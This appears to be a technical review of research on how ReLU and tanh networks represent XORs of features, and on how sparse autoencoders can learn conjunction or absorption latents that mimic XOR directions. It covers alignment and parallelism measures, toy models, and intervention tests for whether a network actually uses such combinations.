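- **Kernel alignment** compares two sets of vectors for the same inputs. For each set, the inner products between all pairs of centred vectors form a matrix K, and the alignment is Tr(K₁K₂)/√(Tr(K₁²)·Tr(K₂²)). Target alignment compares the hidden layer with the labels, and input alignment compares it with the inputs.
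- **The parallelism score** of a is the cosine between the direction in which a moves the activations when b is true and the direction when b is false.
- **Cross-condition generalisation** is the accuracy of a probe for a that is trained with b fixed at one value and tested at the other. Marks ran a test of this kind when he trained a probe on "Alice:" texts and tried it on "Bob:" texts.

Both kinds of network learned the label. Tanh networks scored higher on target alignment, parallelism and generalisation, while ReLU networks scored higher on input alignment. Probes for the divisions the networks weren't trained on, including the XOR, did well on both kinds, but their accuracy rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in Tanh networks. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

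Task accuracy would not have revealed the difference. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) compared ReLU with the sigmoid, another function that levels off at both ends, in 64 three-neuron networks. Performance agreed in 99.4% of cases across all 256 Boolean functions of three bits.

### Parallelism measures the XOR's salience

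In Shah's algebra, turning a on moves the activations by u + x or by u − x, depending on b. If a and the XOR have perpendicular directions with saliences α and β, the cosine between these two movements is

parallelism = (α² − β²)/(α² + β²).

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this relation in a theory of how such directions develop during training. A parallelism score of 1 means the layer has no XOR direction for a and b. At 0.9 the XOR's salience is 23% of a's, at 0.5 it is 58%, and at 0 the two are equally salient. The high parallelism of the Tanh networks therefore implies a weak XOR direction, although Alleman and colleagues don't describe their results this way.

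### When the label is an XOR

A parameter δ controls how easily a line can separate the two classes. At δ = 1 the cluster centres are equally far apart, as before. At δ = 0 they form a square with clusters of the same class at opposite corners, so the label is the XOR of two input features. Intermediate values interpolate between the two arrangements.

At δ = 0, Tanh and ReLU networks both had low target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation, even though they were trained directly on the XOR. Once δ exceeded a small threshold, the hidden layer in Tanh networks largely lost the input structure and mainly represented the label. In ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually with δ, and the hidden layer still strongly represented the inputs at every δ.

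Alleman and colleagues note that one layer cannot reduce the square of four inputs to its labels. A short argument, not in the paper, makes this precise. Call the two input features p and q. ReLU and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so turning p on changes a given neuron's activation in the same direction, if it changes it at all, whether q is on or off.

Comparing a neuron's values at the four corners then shows that its XOR coefficient is never larger than its coefficient for p or for q. So in a first hidden layer that receives p and q along separate directions, their XOR can't be more salient than either. The label's parallelism can't exceed 0, and its target alignment can't exceed 1/√3 (about 0.58). A layer with one group of neurons for each corner reaches both limits.

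A first hidden layer that keeps a trained XOR must also keep some information about the XOR's inputs. It can still merge those inputs, as in the circuit that depends only on p + q, where a probe can recover the XOR but not which input was true.

Tanh networks also need biases to compute XOR. Without a bias, a tanh neuron's output changes sign whenever its input does, but opposite corners of a square centred on zero are each other's negatives and have the same XOR label. For the same reason, an untrained tanh layer without biases has zero correlation with the XOR of any two balanced ±1 features, at any width. But it does contain three-way parities, because these change sign along with the input. Shah's proposal that incidental XORs get weaker as they combine more features therefore does not hold for such a layer.

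### Why ReLU neurons specialise

Alleman and colleagues trace the difference to how gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's input weights w:

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ·f′(w·xᵢ)·xᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the error on cluster i multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. They assume the errors are equally large for all four clusters. If the slope were also the same everywhere, as in a linear network, the weights would move only along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the classes. A neuron comes to distinguish clusters 1 and 2 only if its slope differs between them.

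ReLU's slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Suppose a neuron whose output weight favours clusters 1 and 2 starts slightly active for cluster 1 and inactive for cluster 2. Only cluster 1 changes the neuron's weights, so the neuron's response to cluster 1 grows while its response to cluster 2 lags. Tanh is steepest near zero. If the neuron's weighted sum is 1 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2, the slopes are 0.42 and 1. Cluster 2 then has 2.4 times as much effect on the weights, and the gap between the responses closes.

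The formula also gives a rough estimate of the resulting XOR. If the clusters are perpendicular and have no noise, random initial weights divide the ReLU neurons for each class into four equal groups. One group comes to respond to both clusters in the class, two respond to one cluster each, and one responds to neither. Like the four neuron classes in Newgas's pairwise-AND network, these groups let a probe read any function of a and b. The XOR then has 58% of the label's salience, and parallelism is 0.5. In a Tanh layer under the same conditions, the XOR fades as training continues.

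To find out which property of tanh matters, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU at 1, so that it leveled off at both ends but still bent sharply at zero. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

The noise-free estimate can't explain the clipping result, because clipped and ordinary ReLUs both output zero for negative inputs. The difference is probably due to noise, which lets some samples from cluster 2 activate the neuron. Its response to cluster 2 then catches up, because clipping stops its response to cluster 1 from growing. Consistent with this, the paper finds that ReLU neurons that initially respond much more strongly to one cluster in a class continue to do so without noise, but may not with noise.

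Tanh networks, by contrast, switched abruptly from following the label to preserving the input geometry as training noise increased. The switch happened at lower noise when δ was smaller. Comparing activation functions at a single noise level could therefore miss the difference between them.

### The XOR of two trained labels

Lampinen's experiments did not settle how strong an XOR becomes when a network is trained to output the XOR's two inputs but not the XOR itself. An appendix to the Alleman paper includes such a case, in which four clusters have the labels (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) and the network is trained to output both labels. The only other way to split the clusters into two pairs is by the XOR of the labels.

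Tanh networks again reflected the labels more closely. In the ReLU networks, roughly half the neurons, those connected to both outputs, learned to respond mainly to one cluster each. A neuron that is active for a single cluster carries the XOR as strongly as it carries either label. A Tanh neuron with the same connections responds positively to one cluster, negatively to the opposite one and hardly at all to the other two, so it carries the sum of the two labels but not their XOR.

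These inputs were unstructured too, so the ReLU layer's XOR could have come from them. Yang and colleagues' paper gives formulas for calculating what a layer would create by itself. They apply to very wide layers whose preactivations, the weighted sums before the activation function, follow a Gaussian distribution.

Take preactivations that carry both labels equally strongly and no XOR. The cosine between two clusters is then 1 if they are the same cluster, 0 if one label differs and −1 if both differ. ReLU turns these three values into overlaps of 0.5, 0.159 and 0. The XOR's variance relative to a label's is

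(0.5 − 2 × 0.159 + 0)/(0.5 + 0.159 − 0.159 − 0) ≈ 0.36,

which means a salience of 60%. For the error function, which has nearly the same shape as tanh, the overlaps are k, 0 and −k for some positive k. The numerator is then zero, so no XOR appears. The ReLU layer thus produces a fairly strong incidental XOR from two labels that training did reward, while the tanh-like layer produces none.

### Weight penalties can remove the XOR from ReLU layers

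Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove a result that seems to contradict the experiments. They consider a network with one hidden layer, trained to output several binary labels with a small penalty on the squared weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, every solution with the lowest possible loss has a parallelism of 1. This holds for ReLU and, in the limit of a wide layer, for tanh-like functions. Their simulated ReLU networks also reached a parallelism of 1 through ordinary training.

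The penalty is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Alleman and colleagues' equation for the weights has no penalty, so a neuron's accidental initial preference can persist. Wang and colleagues describe only the best solutions, in which each ReLU neuron responds to one value of one label. With two labels, no neuron depends on both, so the layer doesn't contain their product and no probe can read their XOR. Tanh-like neurons in the best solutions generally mix the labels, but they add them almost linearly, which doesn't create a product either.

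| How neurons carry two trained labels | Activation | Salience of the XOR relative to a label | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| one label per neuron | ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| random mixtures of both | ReLU | 60% | 0.47 |
| random mixtures of both | error function | 0 | 1 |

The table gives values calculated for preactivations without an XOR. These values are consistent with Hoagy's proposal that an XOR can arise because two features share neurons. They also indicate that the sharing matters only if the activation function treats positive and negative sums differently.

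Other work suggests that ReLU-like networks tend to separate functions by neuron. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, individual neurons were divided by function, and an index of separation reached 0.59. In networks with tanh, the index was 0.08 even with the best assignment of neurons found, and the division appeared only along rotated directions.

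van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found the same contrast in wide networks with a weight penalty that depended on the size of the dataset. In a ReLU layer of 500 neurons, three neurons carried the three classes and the rest were largely indifferent to them. In a sigmoidal layer, large groups of neurons shared each code. But the inner products between inputs were similar for both functions. A search for XOR neurons could thus give different answers in two layers that are equally informative to a linear probe.

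Wang and colleagues' result for ReLU requires that no irrelevant direction in the input is stronger than the labels. Yang and colleagues find the same threshold without penalising the hidden layer's weights. If the input contains an XOR no stronger than the two labels, the trained preactivations lose it completely. By their formula, an XOR with twice each label's variance in the input has 36% of a label's variance in the preactivations. An XOR that dominates the input also dominates the preactivations, even though no output uses it. Linear networks lose the XOR however strong it is, and networks with the error function as their activation nearly do. Even when the XOR is weak enough for the preactivations to lose it, applying a ReLU to mixed preactivations creates it again.

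### More clusters and more layers

Alleman and colleagues extended the comparison to 8 and 32 clusters with random balanced labels, arranging the inputs to have a specified kernel alignment with the labels. As that alignment increased, target alignment again rose more steeply in Tanh networks. Parallelism was high with few labels and low with many, because a large set of labels is not parallel. For instance, with four clusters and three distinct balanced labels, the third label has to be the XOR of the other two, so a layer whose representation matches the labels keeps the XOR.

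They also trained networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers on 32 clusters and five labels that had zero alignment with the inputs. In the easy version, each label depended on a nonlinear combination of two input dimensions. In the hard version, each label depended on all five underlying features, as parity does. Alignment with the labels rose from layer to layer while alignment with the inputs fell, and the last layer of the Tanh networks aligned more closely with the labels than that of the ReLU networks, especially on the hard task.

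The limit on a first hidden layer doesn't apply to later ones, because a second layer can read an XOR that the first has made available and ignore p and q. A deep Tanh network could therefore keep a trained parity and lose the features it combines. The alignment scores suggest this, but Alleman and colleagues didn't probe these layers for the separate features.

The contrast also appeared, to varying degrees, in image networks trained to group ten object classes into five labels, including ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues explain the effect of depth with linear networks. With L hidden layers, the final ratio of the XOR's variance to a feature's is a weighted geometric mean of the ratios in the inputs and the targets, with a weight of L/(L + 1) on the targets. If the ratio is 1 in the inputs and 0.01 in the targets, it ends at 0.1 with one hidden layer and at 0.025 with four. Small ResNets trained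 to recognise shape and colour showed the predicted trend across 20 random seeds.

The result also depends on when in training it is measured. When a feature is stronger than the XOR overall, parallelism in linear networks with very small initial weights stays close to 1 for a long time before falling to its final value. An XOR can therefore be almost absent for much of training and become readable later, even though the task hasn't changed.

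Yang and colleagues tested large models by removing one nonlinearity at a time. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they replaced the activation function just before the measured activations with the identity function. The direction from a word to its translation became more consistent in all 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish. Probes generalised at least as well as before in 17 of the 18 pairs, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

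## Co-occurring features and conjunction directions found by sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only test for a feature that the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels to find directions in a layer's activations, so they might reveal ANDs and XORs that nobody thought to test for. They can also learn directions for combinations that the network never computed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

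A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in another network's activations and tries to reproduce them. Its first half, the encoder, passes the activations through one layer of neurons called latents, usually with a ReLU. Its second half, the decoder, has one direction per latent and rebuilds the activations as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its direction, of length 1. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, typically a constant times the sum of the fᵢ, so only a few latents are active on each input. Researchers then treat the learned directions, the dictionary, as candidates for the network's features.

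### Why one direction can cost less than two

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty can favour combinations of features over the features themselves. Suppose x and y have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together with strength 1, so the activation vector is (1, 1). With one latent for x and one for y, the latent activations add up to 2. A single latent along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%.

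If x and y also occur separately, the autoencoder can use three latents, one each for x alone, y alone and both together. A commenter on Till's post gave encoder weights that produce these latents, which are, up to scale, ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y − 1). The first two form the two-neuron XOR circuit, and the third is the AND neuron. The autoencoder can therefore compute both functions itself from a layer that carries only x and y.

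Till also worried that such combinations would crowd out rare features. With three latents, squared error and a penalty weight of 0.1, giving the third latent to the pair results in a lower loss than giving it to a third feature of the same strength if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as that feature.

The decoder direction of a combination latent is still just the sum of the directions of x and y. It lies in the plane of the basic features, and reading the activations along it gives a multiple of x + y, which is neither AND nor XOR. To check whether a layer has a real AND or XOR direction, a researcher can average the activations for each of the four combinations and calculate

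h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0).

If a layer only adds the directions u and v of the two features, its activation with both features present, minus its activation with each one alone, plus its activation with neither, is (u + v) − u − v + 0 = 0. If the layer also has a product term, the result is nonzero.

### Four features in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested Till's argument on a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses four inputs, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, into two hidden numbers with a linear layer, then reconstructs them with ReLU outputs. Every input contains exactly one x and one y, much as an object has one shape and one colour, and the four pairs are equally common. Each active feature has a strength between 0 and 1. The x and y in an input have equal strengths in one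 condition and independent strengths in the other.

After training, x₁ and x₂ pointed in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ did the same along a perpendicular axis. Up to rotation and scale, the hidden state is (x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂). This layer is linear, so it can't contain an AND or XOR direction, and the four-corner check gives zero in both conditions.

Anders and colleagues trained autoencoders on these hidden states with five learning rates and five penalty weights. When the features had equal strengths, the autoencoders mostly learned directions between the axes, such as the one for (x₂, y₁). Only one of the five runs shown for one setting found any basic features. Many runs missed the exact diagonals, which Till thought were the best solution.

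With independent strengths, the autoencoders learned the diagonals more cleanly in almost every setting. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found the basic features, but other runs with the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss. This surprised Anders and colleagues, because the pairs are less prominent in these data.

The penalty explains the preference in both conditions. The table gives the average sum of latent activations, calculated here from the input distributions, for two dictionaries. Each has four directions and reconstructs the hidden state perfectly.

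| Inputs | Directions for x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ | Directions for the four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The last row shows another experiment, in which three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders found the basic features, but not reliably. Anders and colleagues attributed the remaining combinations to the penalty. By this calculation, however, the penalty favours the basic features once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature, so the failures at 75% are more likely due to optimisation. Till suspected that the autoencoders were getting stuck in poor solutions even in the first condition.

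The "pair" latents also behave differently in the two main conditions. With equal strengths, a latent along the (x₂, y₁) diagonal is active only for that pair, so it detects a conjunction. With independent strengths and no bias, the same latent is active on half of all inputs, and only half of those contain the pair. For example, it responds to x₂ with y₂ whenever x₂ is stronger.

In either case, a linear probe can read an XOR from the four diagonal latents, although no linear probe on the hidden state itself can exceed 75% accuracy. Let a mean "x₁ rather than x₂" and b mean "y₁ rather than y₂". Their XOR is true for the pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Adding the latents for those two pairs and subtracting the other two gives a positive number when the XOR is true and a negative one when it is false. Researchers testing whether a network has an XOR direction should therefore probe the network's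 activations, because a probe on the latents may detect an XOR that the autoencoder computed.

### Do the activations reveal the original features?

One commenter objected that the autoencoders had not failed. The plane of x₂ and y₁ has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the commenter argued that the activations contain no information about which pair the experimenters had chosen. On this view, four diagonal directions describe the data just as well as the original four.

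The objection is correct when the features have equal strengths, because every activation then lies on one of the two diagonals. Four features that never occur together, each with its own diagonal direction, would produce the same data, so no method that uses only the activations could distinguish the two descriptions. Anders accepted that the autoencoder isn't really learning composed features in this condition.

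With independent strengths, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the x and y axes, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would produce a visibly different dataset. Positions along the original axes are also statistically independent, while positions along the diagonals are not, because a point at the far end of one diagonal must be at zero on the other. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, could therefore recover the basic features. The sparsity penalty instead favours the diagonals, because they point at the corners of the square, and points near the corners incur the largest penalty.

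A second commenter explained the result by saying that the diagonals are the principal components of both datasets. Anders found this convincing, but it can't be right. The variance is the same in every direction in both conditions, so principal component analysis would not favor the diagonals.

Till proposed penalising dictionary directions for being too similar. Anders and colleagues tried this, and it didn't help. The angles between the diagonals are the same as those between the original axes, so the penalty can't distinguish the diagonals from the axes.

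### Correlation, spare latents and hierarchy

This toy model has as many pairs as basic features. Ten x features and ten y features would give 100 pairs but only 20 basic features, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the basic features in such cases. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) provide some support for this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They generated activations from 70 known features and compared the latents active for a pair with those active for each feature alone. In sufficiently wide autoencoders, the pair activated roughly the union of the two sets, with no need for a special combination.

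Independent features can still produce a combination latent if the autoencoder has more latents than there are features. *Broken Latents*, a post from December 2024, trained an autoencoder with eight latents on four independent features, each present 20% of the time. The autoencoder learned a separate latent for features 0 and 1 together, although they co-occurred in only 4% of inputs. A tied autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, learned only the four features and left the other latents unused. Tying prevents the combination latent because feature 1 would have to inhibit the latent for feature 0 in the encoder but be absent from that latent's decoder direction, and shared weights can't do both.

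Too few latents cause a different kind of mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the more common one. When the second was twice as likely to occur with the first as without it, the latent included some of the second at a low sparsity penalty but not at a high one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. Mixing reduces reconstruction error because it captures part of the feature that has no latent. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features despite the correlation, so correlation alone is not enough to produce combined directions.

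*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders mix correlated features when allowed too few or too many active latents. It proposes a method for choosing the number and reports that the method finds the correct value in toy models.

The case closest to XOR is a hierarchy, in which a child feature such as "dog" occurs only with its parent, "animal". The parent's latent can fail to activate when the child is present, which *A is for Absorption* attributes to sparsity. In the toy version in *Broken Latents*, the child's latent has the direction parent + child, and the parent's latent is active only when the parent is present without the child. Since the child never occurs alone, this latent's activity matches the XOR of the two features. A researcher could easily mistake it for an XOR that the network had computed, even though the activations were just a sum of the feature directions.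 *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* finds that the effect doesn't require perfect co-occurrence if the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

Larger synthetic tests suggest that these problems persist at larger scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations by summing 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies among them. None of the five types of autoencoder they tested recovered the features perfectly. In a different synthetic setup, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features.

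Sparse autoencoders are harder to evaluate on language models because nobody knows the models' true features. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and checked whether the latents active on the noun stayed active. The latents changed far more than the meaning did, so they did not combine as clean unions, as they had in the toy model. Some of this change may come from the language model itself, which could represent a noun differently after an adjective.

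### Checking whether the network uses the combination

A conjunction direction in a dictionary is therefore evidence only about the data and the autoencoder until someone shows that the network computes with it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research, January 2025) also distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Its example is a layer that represents blue and red squares and circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, but an autoencoder with four latents would learn one latent for each coloured shape, because then each input activates one latent instead of two.

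The post proposes addressing this problem with information about the network's computation, such as its weights or the activations of other layers. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, the output weights are enough. Each output depends on the hidden state along one of the original axes, so the network treats x and y separately even in the equal-strength condition, where the activations alone can't show whether it does. Moving the hidden state along the (x₂, y₁) diagonal changes the x₂ and y₁ outputs by the same amounts as moving it along each axis separately would, and no output responds specifically to the pair.

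In larger networks, interventions can test this. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or removes the contributions of chosen latents, leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, and measures whether the joint effect on the network's response equals the sum of the separate effects. A joint effect that differs from the sum shows that later computation combines the features, but not that the layer already had a direction for the combination. As with XOR probes, a fair test for such a direction changes only the part of it outside the plane of the basic features, and a direction that is just x + y has no such part.
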